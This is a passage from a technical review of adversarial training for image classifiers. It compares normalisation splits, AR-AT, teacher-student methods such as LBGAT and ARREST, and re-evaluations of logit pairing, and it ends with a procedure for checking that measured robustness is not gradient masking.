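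| Normalisation | AutoAttack, shared scale and shift | AutoAttack, separate scale and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | 0.48% | 22.51% |
| Layer | 11.80% | 16.90% |
| Group | 14.50% | 18.30% |
| Instance | 1.20% | 16.10% |

Separate scales and shifts helped in every case, as the two-task hypothesis predicts. But shared layer and group normalisation kept much more robustness than shared batch normalisation, which the hypothesis does not explain. Instance normalisation, which normalises each channel of each image separately, failed almost completely. The results favour the two-task hypothesis over the two-domain one, but do not rule out that normalising over the batch also plays some role.

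Results for group normalisation on ImageNet also conflict. A network with fully shared group normalisation was robust in Xie and Yuille's experiment but lost almost all robustness in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiment. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their stronger attack, which counts any wrong class as a success. The training attack may also explain it, since Rebuffi and colleagues used two steps and Xie and Yuille used 30. When Xie and Yuille reduced theirs to five steps, the network with shared batch normalisation lost all of its 20.9% robust accuracy, while the one with split layers lost only 7.1 points. A weak training attack may therefore be especially harmful when clean and attacked images share every parameter.

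### What follows for AR-AT

AR-AT always splits the statistics together with the scale and shift, so the experiments by Waseda and colleagues cannot show which of these produces the gain. Their results support splitting the layers, but not the explanation that this helps by resolving a mixture of distributions.

The two-task hypothesis also suggests why the split matters less in AR-AT than in training without a penalty. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment at 8/255, the split raised AutoAttack accuracy by 39 points. In AR-AT it adds at most about six, because the plain invariance penalty already prevents the severe failure. A ResNet-18 with shared layers still had 46.50% robust accuracy. The penalty and the split seem to be partial substitutes. The modified version of TRADES fits this pattern, since without the split it lost clean accuracy but not robustness.

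Two more training runs would settle much of the question, one giving AR-AT shared statistics with separate scales and shifts, and the other giving it separate statistics with shared scales and shifts. If separate scales and shifts preserve the gain, AR-AT could also work in networks without batch statistics. Waseda and colleagues list such networks as a limitation and leave the extension to layer normalisation open. At 8/255, where Zhang and colleagues found that either part was nearly sufficient, both runs might preserve the gain.

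### Avoiding the mixed batch

A more radical solution is to remove batch normalisation altogether, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*. Their method, NoFrost, uses a residual network that standardises each layer's weights instead of its activations. This keeps the activations in a stable range without depending on other images.

They trained a ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet images and on images attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255. Clean accuracy was 74.06%, compared with 59.28% for the same training with batch normalisation, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 9.36%, compared with 6.23%. The AutoAttack figures come from a faster version that uses only two of the four attacks, so accuracy under the full test could be lower. Rebuffi and colleagues report that removing batch normalisation in this way reduces robustness against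 stronger attacks. The large gain in clean accuracy is better established than the gain in robustness.

Avoiding mixed statistics probably does not explain most of this gain. Instance normalisation also avoids them, but in a smaller ResNet-26 it raised clean accuracy only from 52.65% to 56.78%, while NoFrost reached 70.13%.

More recent work keeps batch normalisation but changes how it estimates its statistics. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) shrinks the estimated means and variances, which adds some bias but reduces noise. In one comparison using batches of 64 and a PGD attack with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), shrinkage raised accuracy from 0.19% to 32.05%. Accuracy near zero is typical of a network without adversarial training, so the result may have little bearing on mixed batches. Shrinkage also left 8.44% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, nearly a third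 of the full pixel range, so the evaluation needs a check for gradient masking.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) avoids mixing clean and attacked images in its batch statistics. The paper concerns certified training, which aims to produce networks whose robustness can be proved mathematically. After a warm-up phase, its network processes only attacked images during training, so every loss uses their batch statistics, which also dominate the running averages used at test time.

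AR-AT cannot leave out the clean images, because its penalty uses their features. It could instead normalise the clean images with the statistics of the attacked batch and keep separate scales and shifts. Zhang and colleagues' results with swapped layers suggest that this would reduce robustness only slightly, at least in training without a penalty.

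## Taking the reference from a second network

AR-AT computes its target features with the same convolutional filters that it is training. The target can instead come from a separate network, called the teacher. The teacher processes the clean image, and the network in training, called the student, processes the attacked one. Only the student is needed at test time.

### LBGAT: a teacher trained alongside the student

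Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, started with a frozen teacher that had seen only clean images. They trained a student to output the teacher's clean logits when it received the attacked images. Their main method, LBGAT, trains both networks together from random weights. If $f_\theta(x')$ stands for the student's logits on the attacked image and $t_\psi(x)$ for the teacher's logits on the clean one, the loss is

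$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_\theta(x'), t_\psi(x)\big) + L\big(t_\psi(x), y\big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $L$ the cross-entropy. At each update, PGD attacks the student, both networks compute their logits, and the gradient of the loss changes both sets of weights. The cross-entropy term keeps the teacher accurate and prevents collapse.

The student has no classification loss of its own. When Cui and colleagues added one on attacked images, the accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 fell from 57.55% to 55.50%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Replacing the squared error with a KL divergence lowered accuracy under PGD-20 to 56.10%. Squared error on logits is the stricter penalty. For example, the logits $(2, 0)$ and $(3, 1)$ give the same probabilities, so their KL divergence is 0, but their mean squared error is 1.

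Cui and colleagues give two explanations for why LBGAT preserves clean accuracy. The more convincing one is that a teacher's logits, unlike labels, carry information about which classes resemble each other, such as dogs and cats. The other is that an attacked image has a higher loss than its clean version, so training that corrects the attacked image also corrects the clean one. But this applies equally to ordinary adversarial training, which has lower clean accuracy.

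### ARREST: fine-tuning towards a frozen copy

ARREST, the method of Suzuki and colleagues, compares features instead of logits and keeps the teacher fixed. It begins with 100 epochs of standard training on clean images. The resulting weights $\theta_0$ serve both as the frozen teacher and as the student's starting point. The student then trains on attacked images for 20 epochs with the loss

$$L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(h_\theta(x'), h_{\theta_0}(x)\big), \qquad \lambda = 50,$$

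where $D$ is the cosine distance and $h$ gives the features just before the final spatial averaging.

During the first ten of these epochs, ARREST also uses noisy replay. For each clean image, it measures the drift $D(h_\theta(x), h_{\theta_0}(x))$ between the student's features and the teacher's. If the drift exceeds a threshold, ARREST adds uniform random noise of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel value to the image instead of attacking it. The usual threshold is 0.134, which corresponds to an angle of 30°. If the teacher's features are $(3, 4)$ and the student's are $(4, 3)$, the drift is 0.04 and ARREST attacks the image as usual. If the student's features are $(3, 0)$, the drift is 0.4 and ARREST adds noise instead. Raising the threshold favours robustness over clean accuracy.

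When the clean image was replayed without noise, robustness did not improve at all during fine-tuning. Suzuki and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between clean and attacked images, which noise partly reduces. As with mixed batches, the network might also learn to treat clean and attacked images differently, and noise would make this harder.

Their ablation on CIFAR-10 adds the components to adversarial fine-tuning one at a time:

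| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.53% | 0% | 95.37% | 0% |
| Adversarial, from random weights | 84.71% | 44.19% | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Fine-tuning only | 84.08% | 45.36% | 87.54% | 48.74% |
| Fine-tuning and feature penalty | 85.11% | 46.01% | 88.52% | 50.20% |
| Fine-tuning and noisy replay | 85.52% | 45.29% | 88.94% | 48.63% |
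| ARREST, complete | 86.63% | 46.14% | 90.24% | 50.20% |

The feature penalty improved both clean and robust accuracy, whereas noisy replay raised clean accuracy by 1.4 points and left robustness almost unchanged. Their gains in clean accuracy roughly add up. (The run with replay alone used a threshold of 45°, because 30° worked less well without the penalty.)

Fine-tuning alone accounts for more than half of the gain in robustness over adversarial training from random weights. For the WideResNet, it accounts for 4.7 of the 6.2 points, but the baseline is the network of Mądry and colleagues from RobustBench, not a new run with matching settings. For the ResNet-18, the gain from fine-tuning is only 1.2 points, and part of that may come from the short schedule, which leaves less time for robust overfitting.

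Suzuki and colleagues attribute ARREST's clean accuracy to preserving the pretrained features. The cosine similarity between the student's and the teacher's features on clean test images was 0.753 after fine-tuning alone, 0.764 with noisy replay, 0.894 with the feature penalty and 0.901 with both. But replay raised clean accuracy more than the penalty did while barely changing the similarity, so preserving features, at least by this measure, cannot fully explain the clean accuracy.

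They also report a similarity of 0.255 for adversarial training from random weights and treat it as a sign of distribution mismatch. That figure is weak evidence of mismatch, because two networks with different random starting weights can learn similar features in different channels. Comparing two independently trained standard networks would show how much of the difference comes from the starting weights.

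The feature penalty did better than a penalty on logits. On the WideResNet, fine-tuning towards the teacher's logits gave 87.45% clean accuracy and 49.62% under AutoAttack, compared with 88.52% and 50.20% for features. The logit penalty used the weight from LBGAT, so some of the difference could come from tuning. Squared and absolute error on the features both came within 0.25 points of cosine distance, so the choice of distance mattered less.

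### Why a separate teacher might help

Waseda and colleagues argue that LBGAT and ARREST succeed for the same reasons as AR-AT. A separate teacher avoids gradient conflict because, like a stop-gradient, it prevents gradients from flowing between the clean and attacked branches. The teacher also has its own normalisation layers, which avoids the mixture distribution problem.

In LBGAT the squared error updates the teacher too, so the claim about gradients needs a qualification. In the earlier one-weight example, the clean input was 2 and the attacked input 1. If the student now has weight $w$ and the teacher weight $v$, both equal to 1, the penalty is $\tfrac12(2v - w)^2$, and its gradient is $-1$ for $w$ and $+2$ for $v$. In the single network, these same two values acted on one shared weight. The harmful pull, $+2$, now acts on the teacher, which nobody will deploy.

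The example also shows that matching a teacher does not make the student invariant. If the teacher stays frozen at $v = 1$, the penalty reaches zero at $w = 2$. The student's attacked feature is then 2, which matches the teacher's clean feature, but the student's own clean feature is 4, so the gap between the two student features has doubled from 1 to 2. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Waseda and colleagues likewise measured a lower cosine similarity between clean and attacked features with LBGAT (0.9236) than with ordinary adversarial training (0.9423).

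#### Varying how many layers the branches share

To test their explanation, Waseda and colleagues trained networks whose clean and attacked branches shared all layers up to a chosen depth and were separate after it. The setups ranged from two completely separate networks to a single fully shared one. Both the plain invariance penalty and AR-AT without split normalisation gave lower robustness when the branches shared weights than when the networks were separate. The complete AR-AT performed as well or better when the branches shared layers.

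This result supports the view that the stop-gradient and split normalisation can replace a second network, but it is weaker evidence about why they can. Separating the branches also means that the deployed network is no longer trained on the clean classification loss, so the two-task hypothesis predicts the same result.

Cui and colleagues had already tried sharing weights in LBGAT. On CIFAR-100, they gave the teacher and the student the same convolutional weights but separate batch-normalisation layers. Compared with using two separate networks, this reduced clean accuracy from 70.03% to 64.89% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.05% to 24.02%.

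The missing stop-gradient may explain the loss of clean accuracy. In AR-AT with the same architecture and dataset, adding a stop-gradient to split normalisation raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points. But it raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.1 points, so adding one to LBGAT probably would not have restored the three points of robustness it lost. The teacher's architecture is another possible cause, because sharing weights required replacing the usual ResNet-18 teacher with a WideResNet.

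#### Asym-TRADES

Waseda and colleagues' other test is the modified version of TRADES discussed earlier, which they call Asym-TRADES. It uses a single network with the loss terms

$$L\big(f(x'), y\big) + L\big(f^{c}(x), y\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p^{c}(x))\big),$$

where $c$ marks outputs computed with the normalisation layers for clean images. If the stop-gradient and separate normalisation explain LBGAT's success, Asym-TRADES should do about as well without a teacher.

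With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, LBGAT reached 85.50% accuracy on clean images and 49.26% under AutoAttack, close to the 85.62% and 48.58% of Asym-TRADES. TRADES was about as robust as Asym-TRADES but more than four points less accurate on clean images. Across five LBGAT runs, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points on both measures, so the difference between LBGAT and Asym-TRADES could be due to chance.

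In the earlier ablation, however, removing split normalisation from Asym-TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy to 49.93% and lowered clean accuracy to 80.90%. Removing the stop-gradient had a similar but smaller effect. These two components may therefore explain why LBGAT is more accurate than TRADES on clean images, but not why a separate network made the plain invariance penalty more robust.

Equal accuracy also does not prove that two methods work for the same reason. Asym-TRADES has a classification loss on attacked images that LBGAT lacks. When Cui and colleagues added this loss to LBGAT, its robustness fell.

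#### Letting the student change the teacher

More recent experiments suggest that letting gradients flow into the teacher can be useful. In *AdaGAT*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained LBGAT on CIFAR-10 with and without letting the squared error update the teacher. Updating the teacher lowered its clean accuracy but made the student more robust to PGD-20.

Their method strengthens this effect by adding a squared error that pulls the teacher's logits on clean inputs towards the student's logits on attacked inputs, while holding the student constant. This corresponds to the part of the invariance penalty that AR-AT removes. At their preferred weight of 2.5, the total pull on the teacher is 3.5 times as strong as in LBGAT. For a WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 52.23% to 53.59%. They don't report the student's clean accuracy in their results tables, so the gain in robustness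 may have come with a drop in clean accuracy.

A likely reason is that a teacher trained only for clean accuracy sets targets that a robust student cannot reach. Moving the teacher towards the student makes them easier to reach. This is safe only because the teacher has its own weights, and it stops helping if the teacher becomes too inaccurate. Raising the weight from 2.5 to 3 lowered robustness slightly.

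### Robust teachers

The teacher can also be robust. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* uses an adversarially trained teacher, with the same architecture as the student, for certified training. The ideal penalty would be the largest squared distance between the teacher's features on the clean input and the student's features on any allowed perturbation of it, but computing this exactly takes too much computation.

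The method therefore combines two approximations. The student's features under a PGD attack give a value that is never too high, while interval arithmetic gives one that is never too low, by calculating a range that contains each feature under every allowed perturbation. Suppose a teacher feature is 2, the student's attacked feature is 1.5, and the range is 1 to 5. The squared distance from the teacher feature is 0.25 for the attacked feature and 9 for the farther end of the range. To mix the two approximations equally, the method moves both ends of the range halfway towards 1.5, which gives 1.25 and 3.25. The penalty is then $(3.25 - 2)^2 \approx 1.56$.

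This penalty improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and certified robustness for several training algorithms, and the students had much higher certified robustness than their teachers. The teacher had to be robust, unlike in LBGAT and ARREST. This may be because a standard network relies on features that small perturbations can change, and a student cannot reproduce those features while keeping its ranges narrow.

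### Costs, and when to use a teacher

A second network takes up memory during training. LBGAT typically uses a ResNet-18 teacher, which doubles the number of weights if the student is also a ResNet-18 but adds only about a quarter if the student is a WideResNet-34-10. LBGAT also stores gradients and optimiser values for the teacher. ARREST's frozen teacher needs neither, but it is as large as the student.

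A teacher adds little to training time, because each update needs only one more clean forward and backward pass, which is short next to the ten-step attack. In timings by Waseda and colleagues on a ResNet-18, LBGAT took 1.50 times as long per batch as ordinary adversarial training, and AR-AT took 1.15 times as long. But TRADES, which has no teacher, took 1.51 times as long. Waseda and colleagues attribute the extra time in LBGAT and TRADES to an attack that also needs the clean image's output.

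ARREST's pretraining can save time, because an adversarial epoch takes about as long as eleven standard ones. Its 100 standard epochs and 20 adversarial epochs take roughly as long as $100 + 20 \times 11 = 320$ standard epochs, plus a little for the teacher's forward passes, while 100 epochs of adversarial training take as long as 1,100. The saving is greater if a suitable pretrained network already exists.

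Dependence on the teacher is harder to plan for, since a frozen teacher passes on its mistakes and a co-trained one can make training unstable. On Imagenette, Waseda and colleagues had to cut LBGAT's learning rate to a tenth of its default because the gradients exploded. LBGAT then reached 80.80% clean accuracy and 50.42% under AutoAttack, both lower than with ordinary adversarial training.

ARREST is a good choice when an accurate pretrained network is available and the student can have the same architecture. A teacher also suits networks without batch normalisation, since it does not require split layers. For larger networks, LBGAT may be preferable to AR-AT if robustness matters more than clean accuracy. In Waseda and colleagues' WideResNet runs, LBGAT's AutoAttack accuracy was 1.8 points higher than AR-AT's on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points higher on CIFAR-100, but its clean accuracy was 2.7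 and 4.3 points lower, respectively.

Using a teacher makes the most sense when a large robust network already exists and the goal is a small one. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained small student networks to match the predictions of a robust WideResNet. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AutoAttack accuracy of MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones, from 45.11% with ordinary adversarial training to 50.86%, and its clean accuracy from 79.99% to 82.19%. The ResNet-18 student reached 52.46% under AutoAttack, 3.4 points more than AR-AT with the same architecture, but its clean accuracy of 82.96% was 4.9 points lower.

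## Checking that the measured robustness is real

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The bound can be very loose, as it was for adversarial logit pairing, a method closely related to the plain invariance penalty.

### The claim for adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, wanted to make adversarial training work on the full ImageNet dataset, where earlier defences had failed against multi-step attacks. They added a penalty on the difference between the logits of each clean image $x_i$ and those of its attacked version $x_i'$. For a batch of $m$ images, the loss is

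$$J + \lambda\,\frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m \|f(x_i) - f(x_i')\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the cross-entropy on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Their reasoning was that ordinary adversarial training asks for the same label on a cat and on the attacked cat, but gives no sign that the attacked cat resembles this particular cat more than any other.

They used targeted attacks in both training and testing. A targeted attack tries to make the model predict one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model confuse two similar dog breeds, and they considered such successes uninformative.

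Kannan and colleagues tested an Inception-v3 network with a budget of 16/255. Its accuracy was 72% on clean inputs and 27.9% under the most damaging of their attacks, none of which took more than ten steps. The same training without the penalty gave 3.9% under attack, and the best earlier defence gave 1.5%. They warned that later attacks might break the defence, and suggested pairing internal features next.

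### Two re-evaluations

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. They kept the original perturbation budget and targeted threat model but let PGD run for up to 1,000 steps. The attack made the model predict the chosen class on 98.6% of images, and the model classified only 0.6% correctly. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Even raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the original evaluation code lowered accuracy considerably.

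Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The 0.6% therefore shows that the released model is not robust and gives strong reason to doubt the published 27.9%, but it is not a direct test of that figure.

Engstrom and colleagues also identified two departures from the min-max objective of adversarial training. First, the released model's classification loss used clean images, so attacked images influenced training only through the pairing penalty. Second, the training attack was targeted, so it did not search for the most damaging perturbation. Robustness to random targets is weaker than robustness to any error. If the logits for a cat image are 5 for cat, 4.5 for dog and 0 for truck, an attack aimed at "truck" has to close a gap of 5, but an untargeted attack only has to close the gap of 0.5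 to "dog".

To see why PGD had needed so many steps, they plotted the loss on a plane through an image, with one axis along the sign of the gradient and the other along a random direction. The network with logit pairing sometimes had a lower loss close to the image and a bumpier loss surface around it than a standard network. PGD took longer to converge on this surface, but at 16/255 it still reduced both networks to almost no accuracy.

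*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, October 2018) extended the test to more datasets and to two other methods from the original paper, which need less computation because they don't use attacks during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two random clean images, usually of different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both had looked competitive with adversarial training in some tests. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images under increasingly thorough PGD attacks, with larger steps in the last two columns.

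| Dataset and training | Default PGD | More steps | More steps and many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, released logit-pairing model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, clean and attacked images | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
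| Same, with adversarial logit pairing | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, attacked images only | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Same, with adversarial logit pairing | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the released model had the highest accuracy under the default attack and the lowest under the thorough one. Adversarial logit pairing still helped somewhat when added to adversarial training. It raised accuracy under attack by 4.1 points when the training images were a mixture of clean and attacked ones. When all the training images were attacked, it raised that accuracy by 0.2 points, or two images out of 1,000, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the gains were real robustness or another effect of a distorted loss surface.

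### How a penalty can mask gradients

In gradient masking, the gradients an attack follows may point the wrong way or vanish. Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by up to 8 in either direction. The true class leads by 2 for changes of up to 5, and its lead then falls steadily to −1 at 8. A change of 8 therefore fools the network, but the gradient at the clean image is zero, so PGD started there never moves. A random start has a 5/8 chance of landing in the same flat region, where PGD also gets stuck.

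In this example, the chance that ten random starts all fail is less than 1%. But in an image with thousands of pixel values, useful starting points can make up a much smaller share of the allowed region. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, ten restarts find the adversarial example about 1% of the time and 10,000 restarts find it almost always. Mosbach and colleagues used 10,000 restarts on MNIST, and for some images only a few of the starts worked.

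An invariance penalty can reward flat regions of the loss surface, where PGD gets stuck. Training computes the penalty on the attacked image that PGD finds, so when the attack makes little progress, the clean and attacked features are nearly equal and the penalty is close to zero. Training can therefore lower the penalty either by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for PGD to find. Ordinary adversarial training has the same problem, since a failed attack also gives a low classification loss, but the penalty adds a second term that falls when the attack fails.

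A penalty based on cosine distance can also make a network seem more robust than it is, because the network can lengthen its features without increasing the penalty. The logits then grow in proportion (ignoring biases). If the true class's logit is 10 higher than each of the others, each other class has a probability of about 0.00005. Multiplying all the logits by 11 raises the difference to 110, and the other classes' probabilities become so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The predicted labels don't change, but the cross-entropy gradient is now exactly zero, so PGD doesn't move from its starting point.

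Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and accuracy was still 79.67% under their automatic version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change the predicted labels, was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 40.22%, so the true robust accuracy was at most that.

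### A defence that passed its own checks

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, acted on the features directly. Their idea was that an attack cannot carry an image into another class if the classes lie far enough apart in feature space. Each class $k$ has a trainable centre $c_k$, and an image of class $y$ with features $z$ adds the loss

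$$\|z - c_y\| - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne y}\big(\|z - c_j\| + \|c_y - c_j\|\big).$$

The first term pulls the features towards the centre of their own class, and the others push them away from the centres of other classes and push the centres apart. Mustafa and colleagues applied this loss at three depths of a 110-layer residual network, alongside cross-entropy.

The loss has a weakness similar to one in the plain invariance penalty. If two class centres lie at 0 and 4 on a line and an image of the first class has the feature 1, its loss is $1 - (3 + 4) = -6$. Doubling every feature and centre lowers the loss to −12, but it would also double an attack's effect on the features, so robustness would not improve. Robustness depends on the distance between classes relative to how far an attack can move an image's features, and the loss does not include how far an attack can move them.

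Combined with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the method gave 91.89% clean accuracy and 46.7% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.03. Mustafa and colleagues then checked for gradient masking. Multi-step attacks were stronger than a single-step attack, and white-box attacks were stronger than images transferred from another network, as expected when gradients are not masked. In a version without adversarial training, accuracy fell as the budget grew. Attacking the complete training loss, including the class centres, lowered the 46.7% only to 44.75%.

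When Croce and Hein tested the defence with AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 0.28%. They may have used a different version of the model, since they list a clean accuracy of 89.16% and a previously reported robust accuracy of 32.32%. Even so, the result counts against the method, because the model they tested was almost completely vulnerable.

An existing kind of attack, Automatic PGD on the ordinary cross-entropy loss, was enough to cause most of the drop, reducing accuracy to 8.16%. The original PGD attack took ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, so a pixel that started at one end of its allowed range could move no further than its clean value. The feature-aware attack was probably limited in the same way. Square Attack would have missed the failure because it left accuracy at 33.91%.

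The original checks can reveal gradient masking but cannot rule it out, because a ten-step attack can succeed more often than a one-step attack and still be much weaker than the strongest attack available.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner wrote in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that any proposed defence must include an attempt at one. If the defender then changes the defence, the tester has to design a new attack.

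By 2020 adaptive attacks were standard practice, but many were incomplete. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences whose creators had tried to evaluate them adaptively. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and the team concluded that nobody can fully automate such tests. AutoAttack, published the same year, is consistent with this conclusion because Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not a final one.

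Adversarial training has survived this scrutiny. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, offers little protection outside the threat model used in training, and persistently reduces clean accuracy. The practical question for an invariance penalty is therefore whether its reported gain over adversarial training is also real.

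### A test procedure

A reviewer can run the following tests in order. All but the last use a single trained network. An image should count as robust only if every attack on it fails.

1. Run PGD with more steps, more random restarts and several step sizes. Accuracy should level off. If it keeps falling, as it did for the released logit-pairing model, the original figure measured the limits of the attack. Some fall is normal: on Tiny-ImageNet, the network trained only on attacked images dropped from 25.5% to 16.3%.

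2. Repeat the attack with several loss functions. A large difference points to a problem with the gradients of one loss, such as logits that have grown too large. In the most extreme case that Croce and Hein found, a CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under automatic PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% with the difference-of-logits ratio.

3. Run the complete AutoAttack. A result a few points below PGD is typical of adversarial training. A collapse, like the fall to 7.03% in the network with shared normalisation, means that the network resists one kind of attack and not others.

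4. Try attacks without gradients, and images made to fool other networks. If either succeeds where the white-box attacks fail, the network's gradients are misleading. Their failure is much weaker evidence. A gradient-free attack left 54.1% for logit squeezing on MNIST, where PGD with restarts left 5.0%. The source of transferred images matters too: the network of Mustafa and colleagues kept 88.80% accuracy on images from a standard network but 71.72% on images from an adversarially trained one.

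5. Attack the regularised features. The usual attacks try to change the label, so training may have hidden only the paths that they follow. An attack that tries to move the features away from their clean values tests whether the penalty has achieved its stated aim. If the features move much further than they did in training and the label changes, the invariance was specific to the training attack. The attack also needs enough steps and restarts, as the case of Mustafa and colleagues shows.

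6. Increase the budget until accuracy reaches zero. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so true robust accuracy on ten balanced classes cannot exceed 10%. A budget of 1 lets the attacker replace any image with any other, and the true figure is 0% unless the network always gives the same answer. Accuracy that stays well above these limits proves that the attack is failing.

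7. Train the network again with several random seeds. This shows whether a gain is larger than the variation between runs. In the ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 by Waseda and colleagues, for example, AR-AT's average lead of 0.17 points over LBGAT under AutoAttack is well within the standard deviation of about half a point. The number of test images also limits precision: at 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 points with 10,000 images and 1.6 points with 1,000.

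AR-AT passes the tests that Waseda and colleagues ran. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was about 52% under PGD-20 and 49% under AutoAttack, a modest gap that gives no sign of masking. They did not attack the features or raise the attack budget until accuracy reached zero. Attacking the features would be the more informative of these two tests, because AR-AT's penalty acts on features that no part of AutoAttack targets directly.

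### Can feature similarity replace an attack?

Waseda and colleagues' measurements for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 do not support treating high similarity between clean and attacked features as a sign of robustness, even though the penalty is supposed to make those features similar. The angles in the table correspond to the average cosine similarities.

| Training | Cosine similarity | Angle | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
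|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty | 0.9985 | 3.1° | 82.93% | 46.50% |
| TRADES | 0.9693 | 14.2° | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| AR-AT | 0.9450 | 19.1° | 87.82% | 49.02% |
| Adversarial training | 0.9423 | 19.6° | 83.77% | 42.42% |
| MART | 0.9390 | 20.1° | 82.15% | 47.83% |
| LBGAT | 0.9236 | 22.5° | 85.00% | 48.85% |

With only six networks, the rank correlation of −0.2 between similarity and AutoAttack accuracy is no evidence of a relationship in either direction. The clearest comparison is between the plain penalty and LBGAT. Attacks turned the features by about 3° in one network and 22° in the other, but accuracy fell by 36 points in both.

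Angles cannot be compared directly across networks, because their effect depends on their size relative to the separation between classes. When representations have partially collapsed, a rotation of 3° can be enough to change the label.

A weak attack can also make feature similarity misleading, because the measurement compares the features of clean and attacked images. An attack that gets stuck near the clean image produces both high similarity and high accuracy, so the two measurements would appear to confirm each other.

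Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how far an attack moved an image's features. To correct for the scale of each network's features, they divided this distance by the typical distance between clean images' features in the same network. They also counted how often an attacked image's ten nearest clean neighbours included its own clean version, and tested whether clean and attacked features followed the same distribution. They made all three measurements on a three-dimensional map of the penultimate layer's features.

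Ismalej and colleagues trained 48 small fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images. They trained 45 of the networks with one of three single-step attacks, which differ in how they scale the gradient. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the full budget, and the other two divide the gradient by its Euclidean length or by its largest entry. When each network was tested on the attack it had trained on, the networks trained with the largest-entry attack lost the least accuracy, but their features moved the furthest. At the highest budget, the average displacement was 0.233 of the typical distance between images, and only 30% of attacked images had their clean version among their nearest neighbours.

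Ismalej and colleagues conclude that accuracy and geometry can rank defences in opposite orders. They acknowledge that this reversal comes largely from unequal tests. The networks with the best scores faced the largest-entry attack, which is an easier test than the sign method. For a gradient of $(1, 0.1)$ and a budget of 8, the sign method changes both pixels by 8, while the largest-entry attack changes them by 8 and 0.8. In one comparison at equal budgets, an undefended network lost 23.2 points of accuracy under the sign method and 5.5 points under the largest-entry attack.

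When every network faced the sign method at the highest budget, accuracy and geometry gave the same ranking:

| Training | Accuracy lost | Normalised displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| Largest-entry attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| Sign method | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

Training with the largest-entry attack removed 28% of the displacement but only 16% of the loss in accuracy. The networks were small and the attacks were single-step, so these figures may not hold for a ResNet under AutoAttack. Ismalej and colleagues also say that measuring geometry does not replace measuring accuracy.

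Feature measurements are more useful for explaining the result of a strong attack. If the attack changes the predicted labels but hardly moves the features, as with the plain penalty, the classes are probably too close together in feature space, and a larger $\gamma$ is unlikely to help. If the attack moves the features a long way but the predictions stay correct, the robustness comes from something other than invariance.

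## How the gains compare with established defences

AR-AT improves on established defences mostly in clean accuracy. Its lead in robust accuracy is smaller, and on CIFAR-100 a better-trained baseline removes it.

### Results on CIFAR and Imagenette

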